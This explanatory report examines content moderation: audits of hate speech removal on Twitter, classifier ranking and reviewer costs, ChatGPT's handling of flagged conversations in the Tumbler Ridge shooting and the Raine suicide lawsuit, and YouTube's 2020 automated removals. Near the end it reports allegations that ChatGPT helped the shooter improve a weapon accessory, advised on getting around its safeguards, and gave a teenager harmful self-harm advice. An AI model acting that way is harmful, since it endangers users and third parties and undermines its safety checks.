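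The new audits also include at least one clear disagreement about policy. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger their privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Measuring a classifier could not have revealed this problem, because Pornhub's managers had chosen not to introduce the check.

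ChatGPT will come under the same regime because the Commission added it to the list of the largest services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services that joined the list in 2024 had their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit will probably appear in 2027.

Researchers who can collect a random sample of posts can label it themselves without waiting for auditors, as Tonneau and colleagues did with a day of tweets. The Act gives them a right to certain data for this purpose. But the European Commission preliminarily concluded that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access even to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

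## Whether harm is missed or left alone: an audit of hate speech on Twitter

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, academic researchers could download public tweets in bulk. One such collection contains about 375 million tweets and retweets from a full day around 21 September 2022, each captured about ten minutes after it appeared. Tonneau and colleagues drew samples from this collection, had people label them, and checked five months later which tweets were still online. They also tested whether software could have found the hateful tweets, and estimated how many reviewers Twitter would have needed to deal with them.

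A random sample includes hateful tweets that no user reported and no classifier flagged, which a platform's own count of removals leaves out. The samples cover eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries where people mainly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). For each language and country, the researchers took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in a way that favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000 tweets.

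Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy at the time. An attack on people for their race, religion, gender or a similar characteristic counted as hateful, while other abuse counted only as offensive. The annotators' agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lead author rechecked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful.

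On average across the eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. That amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day, of which about 11,000 threatened or called for violence. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one about every two days. A French speaker would see more than one a day, and a Portuguese speaker about one every five days.

### What had disappeared after five months

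The random language samples contained 706 hateful tweets, and 144 of them, or 20.4 percent, were gone by February 2023. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 61 of these, which made up 8.6 percent of all the hateful tweets. Either Twitter or the author had deleted the other 83 individually, but Twitter's data did not show which. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6 and 20.4 percent of the hateful tweets.

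People also delete harmless tweets, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, so the researchers compared hateful tweets with neutral ones. They adjusted for language and for features of the tweet and its author. Annotators had also labelled scams and adult content in part of the sample, so the researchers could compare hateful tweets with other content Twitter restricted.

| Content | Tweets found | Gone after five months | Adjusted difference from neutral tweets |
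|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 706 | 20% | +0.2 points |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% | +17 points |
| Scams | 147 | 56% | +29 points |

Other methods of calculation give a difference of up to 2.8 points for hate speech, still far below the other two. Twitter had suspended 8.4 percent of the users who posted a hateful tweet and 8.2 percent of those who did not.

But Twitter probably did act against some hate. Tonneau and colleagues compared users who had posted hate with users who had posted something neutral, matching them by language and accounting for their other tweets that day and their type of account. Those who had posted hate had 1.7 times the odds of suspension. For scams and adult content, the odds were 4.6 times as high.

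Of the 60 violent tweets, 12 (20 percent) had disappeared, almost exactly the same rate as for non-violent hateful tweets. One that remained called for the eradication of an indigenous people. But with so few violent tweets, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. Tweets that all three annotators called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those only one called hateful. In the language samples, hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, while the country samples showed no clear relationship.

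Twitter removed scams almost entirely by suspending accounts, which explains 78 of the 83 that disappeared. A scammer often uses a new account with few followers to post the same thing many times, so software can catch the account without analysing what its posts mean. Someone who tweets abuse about migrants between comments on football is harder to spot this way, so the figures for scams don't show that Twitter could have removed hate just as well if it had wanted to.

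Tonneau and colleagues checked for this by adjusting for signs of automation, such as how often an account tweets and its ratio of followers to accounts followed. These signs and other account details explained only about a quarter of the gap for scams. The true share may be larger, because Twitter could see much more than the researchers could, including the devices and internet addresses behind each account. The comparison shows that Twitter could enforce a rule on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that Twitter could have found hate as easily as scams.

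### Why a poor classifier can be a good sorter

The researchers ran several kinds of detector on the labelled tweets to find out how well software could detect the hate. Perspective, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity, was the best conventional classifier in every language. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released three years after the tweets appeared.

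None of the classifiers could have moderated Twitter alone. No threshold gave Perspective both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. The task is hard because only about 290 in every 100,000 tweets are hateful. A classifier that recognised 80 percent of those and wrongly flagged only 2 percent of the others would flag 232 hateful tweets and 1,994 harmless ones. If Twitter removed every flagged tweet, about nine in ten removals would be mistaken.

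The same scores are much more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores, which in the example means 145 hateful tweets in the top 3,200. Removing all 3,200 automatically would take down 3,055 tweets that break no rule against hate. But 3,200 tweets picked at random would contain only about nine hateful ones, so a reviewer who reads the top 3,200 instead finds 16 times as many.

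A classifier that removes posts has to be right about each one, whereas one that sorts posts for human review only has to rank hateful posts above most of the others. If the sorter mistakes a plain insult for hate speech, a reviewer loses perhaps half a minute, but the same mistake under automatic removal deletes a user's legitimate tweet.

The sorting worked far better in some languages than in others. The researchers measured it by average precision, which is roughly the share of tweets a reviewer has seen so far that are hateful, averaged over the points in the list where hateful tweets appear. A randomly ordered list would score about the same as the share of all tweets that are hateful. The English list scored 0.11, nearly 60 times as high as a random list, while the Turkish list scored 0.02, only about four times as high.

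Even with a good list, reviewers would have to read a very large number of tweets to find most of the hate. The team's earlier paper, *HateDay* (2024), calculated that reviewing the top 1 percent of tweets would catch only 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most languages. Catching more than 80 percent would require reviewing at least 10 percent of all tweets. Users posted nearly 100 million original tweets in the eight languages that day, so reviewers would have had to read almost ten million.

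The test of GPT-5.1 is weaker evidence of what language models can do. The prompt gave the model a short definition of hate speech that included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which seems broader than the definition the annotators used. The Bluesky test showed that detailed instructions can make models flag far fewer posts, so a better prompt might have raised GPT-5.1's precision considerably. The researchers also asked the model for only a yes or no on each tweet, so they had no scores to rank the tweets by. They did not try it as a second check on the tweets that Perspective ranked highest, and newer models may do better at either task.

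### Simulating a team of reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues next simulated a pipeline in which software sorts the tweets and people make the decisions. Each tweet's place in the queue depends on

hate score × log(1 + e)

where the hate score runs from 0 to 1 and e is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. A tweet with a score of 0.9 and three interactions gets a priority of about 1.25. One with a score of 0.4 and 50 interactions gets 1.57, so reviewers see it first even though it is less likely to be hateful. The logarithm keeps viral tweets from taking over the queue. With 5,000 interactions instead of 50, the second tweet's priority would only about double.

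Reviewers work down the list until they run out of time. Each one judges 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people judge every tweet, so the number of tweets a team can finish in a day is

moderators × 100 × 8 / 3

or about 267 per moderator. The simulation assumes that the reviewers always reach the right decision and that Twitter removes a hateful tweet before anyone else sees it. The result is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that falls on the ones the reviewers reached.

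A tweet with no early interactions gets a priority of zero, whatever it contains. Two thirds of hateful tweets had no early interactions. Ignoring them does little harm, measured by engagement, because 11 percent of hateful tweets drew 80 percent of the engagement. But ranking by early interactions would be a bad rule for a threat sent as a reply to one person.

The researchers took the number of reviewers from counts that X published for each language in late 2023. They assumed that 31 percent of these reviewers worked on hate speech, because that was its share of X's manual decisions in 2024. On average across the six languages with published counts, these hate speech reviewers would have prevented 24.5 percent of exposure. The reduction would have been substantial in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

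The researchers then calculated the wage cost of preventing 80 percent of exposure, starting from $20 an hour for English and adjusting for prices elsewhere. They compared this cost with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion and with the largest fines regulators could impose.

| Tweets covered | Yearly cost of preventing 80% of exposure | Largest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue, or about $66 million | 10% of worldwide turnover, under Britain's Online Safety Act |
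| German | $21 million | €50 million, under the German law then in force |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million | No single law covers all of these tweets |

Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three would cut these costs by two thirds. Trying to catch 80 percent of hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone sees, would roughly double the cost for all eight languages, to 16.6 percent of revenue.

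### Whether resources were the obstacle

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persisted because of how Twitter allocated its resources, not because of technical limits. Their evidence for this is stronger for some languages than for others.

Preventing 80 percent of exposure in all eight languages would take about 21,700 full-time positions. Based on the wages in the study, English would need only about 1,100 and German about 470. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the rest, largely because the classifiers sort tweets in those languages so badly that reviewers must read huge numbers of harmless ones. Hiring reviewers looks affordable in English and German, but a better classifier might prevent more harm for the same money in Arabic and Turkish, so detection could well be the limiting component there.

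The number of reviewers may also have mattered less than the order in which they reviewed tweets. In the simulation, even the number of reviewers Twitter reported was enough to reduce harm meaningfully in English, French and German. On Twitter itself, hateful tweets were removed hardly more often than neutral ones, and there was no sign that Twitter removed the most visible hate first. The simulation's generous assumptions explain some of the difference, but Twitter could perhaps have prevented more harm with the reviewers it already had.

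The simulation's most generous assumption is that engagement is known in advance. It ranks tweets by their first ten minutes of engagement and then measures success by the same ten minutes. A real service learns about those interactions only after they happen, too late to prevent them. It would have to predict which tweets will spread later, and it would sometimes be wrong. Likes and replies are also only a rough guide to views, which the researchers could not see. Preventing 80 percent of actual exposure would probably take more reviewers than it does in the simulation.

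The simulation also leaves out wrongful removals. If reviewers read the top 3,200 tweets in the earlier example and wrongly remove 1 percent of the harmless ones, they will remove 31 harmless tweets along with at most 145 hateful ones. Having three reviewers vote on each tweet would prevent many of these mistakes, but not the ones that reviewers share.

Other choices probably make the estimated cost too high. Twitter's own software could use an account's history and other users' reports, which the public classifiers did not have. Three reviewers per tweet is also more than large platforms normally use.

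The staffing figures date from a year after the tweets, after X had cut its workforce. Twitter may therefore have had more reviewers in September 2022 than the simulation includes. If so, understaffing explains less of the hate that stayed up, and poor routing or a reluctance to remove tweets explains more.

The change of owner complicates the enforcement figures too. Musk took over about five weeks after the tweets appeared, and the researchers checked them in February 2023. They think most removals would have happened in the first weeks, under the old management, but they had no dates to confirm this. They did rule out the possibility that Musk's decision to restore suspended accounts brought hateful tweets back. They found 31 restored accounts among nearly 400,000 authors, and none of those accounts' tweets in the sample was hateful.

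The study covers text from a single day. A day with a terrorist attack or an election could have far more hate speech, and detecting it in videos or images might require different tools and slower reviews.

A larger problem is that nobody outside Twitter knows what scores its classifiers gave these tweets. A tweet may have gone unnoticed, waited in a queue until interest in it had passed, or reached a reviewer who decided to leave it up. Widely available software could have ranked about half of the hateful tweets near the top of a list, so it is hard to excuse Twitter on the grounds that hate was impossible to find, but this does not prove that anyone there had found it.

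Whether fines outweigh the cost of reviewers depends on how likely regulators are to impose them. German law already required Twitter to delete illegal hate speech, yet only 12 of the 74 hateful German tweets had disappeared, a rate no better than in other languages. Germany's fines under the law were for failures such as incomplete reports and missing complaint channels. The first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules. A company that saw a one in ten chance of a €50 million fine would expect to save money by risking it instead of spending $21 million a year on reviewers.

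### What other audits found

An experiment on Twitter comes closer to separating hate that the company missed from hate it chose to leave up. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, found that reporting randomly chosen hateful posts made Twitter more likely to remove them. The experiment covered 6,000 tweets, half of which were reported, according to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022). The reports should have made little difference if Twitter had already looked at every tweet and decided to keep it, so it had probably missed at least some of this hate. Reporting did not make the users who posted the tweets any less likely to post hate again.

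The registry entry for a related experiment, *Content moderation and welfare*, gives an earlier estimate of how much hate Twitter removed. Within a month, the company acted on 3.6 percent of tweets that most annotators considered hateful, and on 9.1 percent of those that all of them did. The 3.6 percent is well below Tonneau and colleagues' 20.4 percent, but they waited five months and could not exclude tweets that users had deleted themselves. Twitter also seems to have acted more often on clear cases, a pattern that Tonneau and colleagues did not find.

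Campaign groups have also tested platforms, usually by reporting posts they consider hateful and counting how many are later removed. The platform therefore cannot say that nobody told it about the posts. But the groups choose the posts themselves, as HateAid did in its test, so their results are not representative.

The results for Twitter and Facebook are mostly poor. In 2022, before Musk's takeover, five large platforms failed to act on 89 percent of the anti-Muslim posts in one such test, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Big Tech platforms fail to act on 89% of anti-Muslim hate speech*. Twitter removed 3 of 105 posts and Facebook 7 of 125, SBS News reported. The group's *New Report* (2023) found that X, under Musk, left up 259 of 300 posts. By then X had sued the group over earlier findings, which X called false, according to Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not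 moderating hate speech* (2023). In early 2026, X removed 11 of 30 anti-Muslim posts that another group had reported, according to Middle East Eye. These samples are too small and too different from one another to show whether moderation improved or got worse under Musk.

Platforms can also remove a smaller share of reported messages when they receive more reports. *A feast for trolls* (2021) describes a project in which volunteers reported about 1,250 toxic messages to social media platforms, which removed 40 percent of them. The share removed fell from nearly 60 percent in the early months to 30 percent later, as the number of reports tripled. The platforms may have struggled with the extra work, or the newer volunteers may have reported less serious messages.

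The World Jewish Congress collected 754 antisemitic posts from users across Europe and checked them in May 2026. Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026) reports that 81 percent were still online. Platforms had removed 19.5 percent of the reported posts and 18.2 percent of the unreported ones, a small difference that seems to contradict the Twitter experiment. But people reported posts most often on Facebook, which also had the lowest removal rate, so reporting could have made removal more likely on every platform and still made almost no difference to the combined figures. Jiménez-Durán avoided this problem by choosing at random which tweets to report.

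The same data suggest that severity can matter. Of the 232 posts that called for harm to Jewish people, 81 (35 percent) had disappeared, compared with 11 percent of all the other posts. On Twitter in 2022, violent and non-violent hate had disappeared at the same rate. The gap between 35 and 11 percent could reflect which platforms the violent posts were on, but it is large enough to be a reason not to assume that every platform ignores severity.

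TikTok removed 64 percent of the posts in its part of the sample, while every other major platform removed less than 15 percent. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026) describes a smaller test by the campaign group StopAntisemitism, in which TikTok acted on 48 percent of the posts the group flagged, again more than Instagram or X. All these companies could buy or build similar classifiers, so the gap may reflect how many reviewers they employ or how willing they are to remove posts. It may also reflect differences in the posts, since the groups did not test the same material on each platform.

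Some hate speech is easy to find. *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports 464 posts by accounts in the United States that researchers found with X's own search tool. Of these, 160 called for people to burn mosques and 110 called for people to kill Muslims, all in plain language. X could have run the same searches, but they only return posts that are still online, so they cannot show what share X had already removed.

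Removing every match automatically would be a mistake, though. Tonneau and colleagues searched their full day of tweets for nine phrases that call for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. They read the 90 matches and found only five genuine calls for violence. At 100 tweets an hour, one reviewer could have checked all 90 in less than an hour.

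## Two ChatGPT cases in which flagged conversations preceded deaths

Outsiders never learned whether Twitter's software had flagged the hateful tweets that stayed up. More is known about two ChatGPT cases. In one, OpenAI's software flagged a user eight months before she killed eight people. In the other, a 16-year-old boy took his own life. His parents' lawyers say the software had flagged hundreds of his messages.

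A chatbot provider can intervene in a way that a social network can't, because its model writes the replies. ChatGPT can refuse a request or steer the user towards help. But no bystander can report a private conversation the way a classmate might report a threat on Instagram, so OpenAI depends heavily on software to find the dangerous ones.

OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and lists of blocked terms for this. Its reviewers also consider the user's behaviour over time, because a message that seems harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern. The most serious cases, a small share of the total, then get a closer investigation.

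A banned user may still carry out an attack, so the hardest decision is often whether to tell anyone else. OpenAI says it tells no one but the user about most of its bans, including those for violence.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

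In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

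The letter also describes a looser referral criterion. OpenAI now accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under this criterion if it discovered the account today.

The company says that the same facts would now lead to a different decision, which is unusually direct evidence about which part failed. But it made that judgment after the attack, knowing what the user had done. A fairer test would mix her conversations with those of other banned users and give them all to reviewers who did not recognise the case.

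O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criterion with experts "several months ago", so some of this work probably started before the attack. The letter doesn't mention reviewing older bans under the new criterion. Without such a review, a looser criterion helps only with accounts reviewed later. A company could avoid this by reviewing its most serious past bans again whenever it changes the criterion.

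After the ban, the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for finding returning offenders missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders, direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence.

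### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" and had earlier said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting, as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

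Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented it. The police would have had to identify the user, find lawful grounds to do something, and choose a step that still had an effect eight months later. The chance of success is roughly

P(prevented) = P(police identify the user) × P(they act, given that) × P(the action works, given both)

If these chances were 80, 50 and 30 percent, a referral would have had a 12 percent chance of preventing the attack. The figures are invented, but they show why a referral can be well worth making and still fail most of the time. They also show that preventing an attack depends on steps outside the company as well as on the criterion.

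It is also unclear what the reviewers saw in June. If the user had described violence only as fiction, the reviewers' decision may have been reasonable under either criterion. If she had described a real wish to hurt people but no date or place, the old criterion excluded the kind of case that most needed further review.

### The cost of a looser criterion

People discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are writing novels, following the news or angry with a colleague. A criterion that doesn't require a target, a weapon or a date will catch more dangerous users, but also more of these people.

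OpenAI said in February that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose that 90 of them are planning an attack. A strict criterion would lead the company to report 45 of these planners and one in every 100,000 other users. A looser criterion would lead it to report 54 planners and two in every 100,000 other users.

| Criterion | Planners reported | Other users reported | False referrals per real one |
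|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45 | 9,000 | 200 |
| Looser | 54 | 18,000 | about 333 |

The looser criterion adds nine real referrals and 9,000 false ones. If each real referral has a 12 percent chance of preventing an attack, the change prevents about one attack. Whether that justifies 9,000 false referrals depends on what the police do with them. Checking existing records does little harm to an innocent person, but sending armed officers to someone's door could be dangerous, especially if that person is in a mental health crisis. Police who receive too many weak referrals may also take longer to reach the serious ones.

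The loss of privacy also affects users whom OpenAI never reports. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its staff review some conversations and may contact the police, the German news site heise online concluded that the company apparently reads chats when in doubt, and asked whether it scans all of them (heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). Some users may stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people who have told nobody else about their violent thoughts and whom ChatGPT might have persuaded to seek help.

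O'Leary promised to continue "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The most useful figures to publish would be the number of referrals and the share that police considered credible, which outsiders could use to replace the invented numbers in the table.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their law firm, Edelson PC, sets out their allegations.

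According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image Adam sent from September 2024. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50 percent confidence and 23 with over 90 percent. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. Yet the lawyers say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

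If these figures are right, a threshold set too high does not explain the lack of intervention. A service that acted only on scores above 90 percent would still have had 23 occasions to act. A rule based on the whole account, such as sending a user to a reviewer after ten flagged messages in a week, would also have applied by April. Such a rule would also flag some novelists and grieving relatives, and the complaint does not estimate how many.

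The complaint also alleges that detection failed. According to the lawyers, the last photograph Adam sent showed immediate danger but scored 0 percent for self-harm on OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that developers can use to check text and images. The lawyers may have run his messages through this tool after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not necessarily what its live systems recorded at the time.

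OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said Adam had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and he told it that people had ignored his cries for help (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). OpenAI also blames any harm partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

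The referrals to help are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the death, but they weaken any suggestion that the danger was hard to detect. If ChatGPT told the boy to seek help more than 100 times, it responded to signs of risk each time. It is still disputed whether ChatGPT also gave him harmful advice, as the complaint alleges, and whether OpenAI should have done something other than have the model repeat its suggestion.

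### What a self-harm flag could trigger

Four months after Adam's death, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described how the company handled threats to others differently from suicide risk. If software detected a user planning to hurt others, it sent the conversation to a small team who could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. The company had trained ChatGPT to respond with empathy and suggest a crisis line when a user talked about suicide. Classifiers could also block replies that went against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors.

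So a self-harm flag could stop one of ChatGPT's replies. But the description mentions no human review of self-harm cases and no alert to a parent, and it says OpenAI did not refer such cases to the police because the conversations were private. This partly supports the allegation that nothing connected detection to action, though the system may have worked differently in April.

Alerting someone else has risks, since a police visit can frighten a person in crisis and a teenager may be hiding from the parent who would receive the alert. But a human therapist would have to report a patient who was in danger, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) points out. A therapist usually knows the patient, though, while OpenAI's reviewers would have to judge a stranger from text.

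The lawyers also object to the instructions OpenAI gave the model. According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. Although outright refusal might leave a desperate person feeling rejected, a longer conversation relies more on safeguards that, by OpenAI's own account, can become less reliable as the exchange continues.

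OpenAI's tests may have missed that problem. The complaint cites figures from the company's GPT-5 system card, which suggest that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions safely 100 percent of the time in single-question tests but 73.5 percent of the time in tests with several turns.

OpenAI has since added some of the links that the complaint says were missing. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can alert parents to signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their chosen contact. Reviewers then assess the case, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI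 acknowledges that these messages may not always reflect what the user is going through. The feature helps only people who have nominated a contact, which someone in crisis may not have done.

OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT, which can now use summaries of earlier warning signs. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, this improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These evaluations measured the model's replies, not whether anyone follows up on a flag.

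### What different repairs would have changed

The same investment could have had very different effects in the two cases.

| Change | Tumbler Ridge | Raine, if the allegations are right |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection of dangerous messages | No effect on the first account, which software had already flagged | Might have blocked the reply to the last photograph |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Another chance to review the user | No effect |
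| More reviewers | Little effect, since reviewers had already seen the first account | No effect unless self-harm flags reached them |
| Looser criterion for telling the police | A referral in June 2025 | No effect if OpenAI referred no self-harm cases |
| Alerts to parents about self-harm | Probably no effect | A chance for the family to step in, if they had linked their accounts |

For the first Tumbler Ridge account, the limiting factor was the criterion that reviewers applied. In Adam Raine's case, it was allegedly the lack of a route from a flag to a person who could help. Managers control both, which supports the view that safety lies in policy and management. But a looser criterion would not have helped in June 2025 if software had not found the account, and alerts to parents also depend on detection.

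In autumn 2026, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory the Tumbler Ridge shooter had made, helped her improve it and advised her on getting around its safeguards. If the reporting is accurate, the model also failed, and a better referral criterion would have addressed only part of the problem.

The chats should soon provide more evidence. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep them secret and ordered their release on 8 December. The order excludes passages about weapons and explosives and allows some narrow redactions. The judge called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue". She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press.

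### Lawsuits and the duty to warn

The ruling came in lawsuits by survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia, who accuse OpenAI of negligence. Thirty witnesses had announced new suits in early September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for them because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

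OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026)). Those institutions would also have had to act on any referral. The province's privacy commissioner is investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court there to challenge an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

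A California court has combined several other cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)). In October, eight American states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of various illegal activities (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)).

In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI staff had reviewed the account and considered calling the police. If courts hold companies responsible only for conversations their staff have read, a company could reduce its risk by reading fewer. A duty to look for dangerous conversations would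 remove that incentive but also require companies to monitor private chats more closely.

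## What happened when platforms used fewer human reviewers

A single case such as Tumbler Ridge cannot show how much harm reviewers usually prevent. Periods when a platform suddenly had fewer reviewers are more useful, because they resemble the test of weakening one part of the pipeline and measuring the change in harm. But every platform that lost reviewers changed something else at the same time.

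### YouTube in the spring of 2020

In March 2020, YouTube began sending reviewers home because of the coronavirus pandemic, which left it with far less review capacity. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company decided to let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. The alternative was to act only on what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online.

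From April to June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, its highest quarterly total up to then. The company said this was more than double the previous quarter's total, but WARC, a marketing research service, puts that total at 6.1 million, which is slightly more than half of 11.4 million. WARC also says 6.1 million was about two million below normal, so the April to June total was about 40 percent above that of a normal quarter.

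MyJoyOnline reports the exact number of appeals in each quarter, and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives approximate numbers of reinstated videos.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
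| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last row is only a lower bound on the share of removals that were wrong, because fewer than 3 percent of removals led to an appeal. Many people may not have bothered to appeal the removal of a video that hardly anyone had watched. They also had less reason to appeal than usual, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that no person had reviewed. The quarterly figures are also slightly mismatched, because Google counts a reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, even if the removal came earlier.

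The true error rate could have been much higher. When reinstatements rose from 25 to 50 percent of appeals, the ratio of successful to failed appeals tripled, from 1:3 to 1:1. Suppose that in both quarters, users whose videos were wrongly removed were six times as likely to appeal as those whose videos were correctly removed. The ratio of wrongful to correct removals would then also have tripled. If 5 percent of removals were wrong before the pandemic, about 14 percent would have been wrong during it, or roughly 1.5 million videos, nearly ten times the number YouTube reinstated.

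Later quarters suggest that the spring of 2020 was unusual. Google (2022) reports that from July to September 2022, YouTube removed 5.6 million videos and reinstated about 29,000, or 0.5 percent of removals. In another quarter, it removed 9.5 million and reinstated about 72,000, or 0.8 percent.

These figures reflect a change of threshold as well as a loss of reviewers. In the earlier example of a million posts, reviewers check 10,000 posts and catch 810 of the 900 that break a rule. If all the reviewers are sent home and the service leaves the 10,000 posts up, it misses the 810 violations they would have caught. If it removes all 10,000 instead, it catches all 900 violations but also takes down 9,100 harmless posts. The same loss of staff can therefore appear almost entirely as misses or almost entirely as wrongful removals, depending on what managers tell the software to do.

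YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than for other types of harm, and removals in these two areas more than tripled. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, with 3.8 million videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Some of these were dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. In terms of the threshold formula, YouTube treated a miss in these areas as especially harmful, and it made wrongful removals less harmful by withholding strikes.

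YouTube also says that in a normal quarter its reviewers approve millions of videos that software has flagged. Without enough reviewers, those videos were the most at risk of wrongful removal. Much of the reviewers' usual work therefore protected people who had broken no rule.

It is less clear that the extra removals protected viewers. Axios reports that only 42 percent of the removed videos had no views, although software that does not wait for a reviewer should remove more videos before anyone sees them. The share was 64.7 percent in the last quarter of 2019, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. But it had already fallen from 80.5 percent in the spring of 2019, so the shortage of reviewers may not explain the later drop. The broader removals may also have included many older videos.

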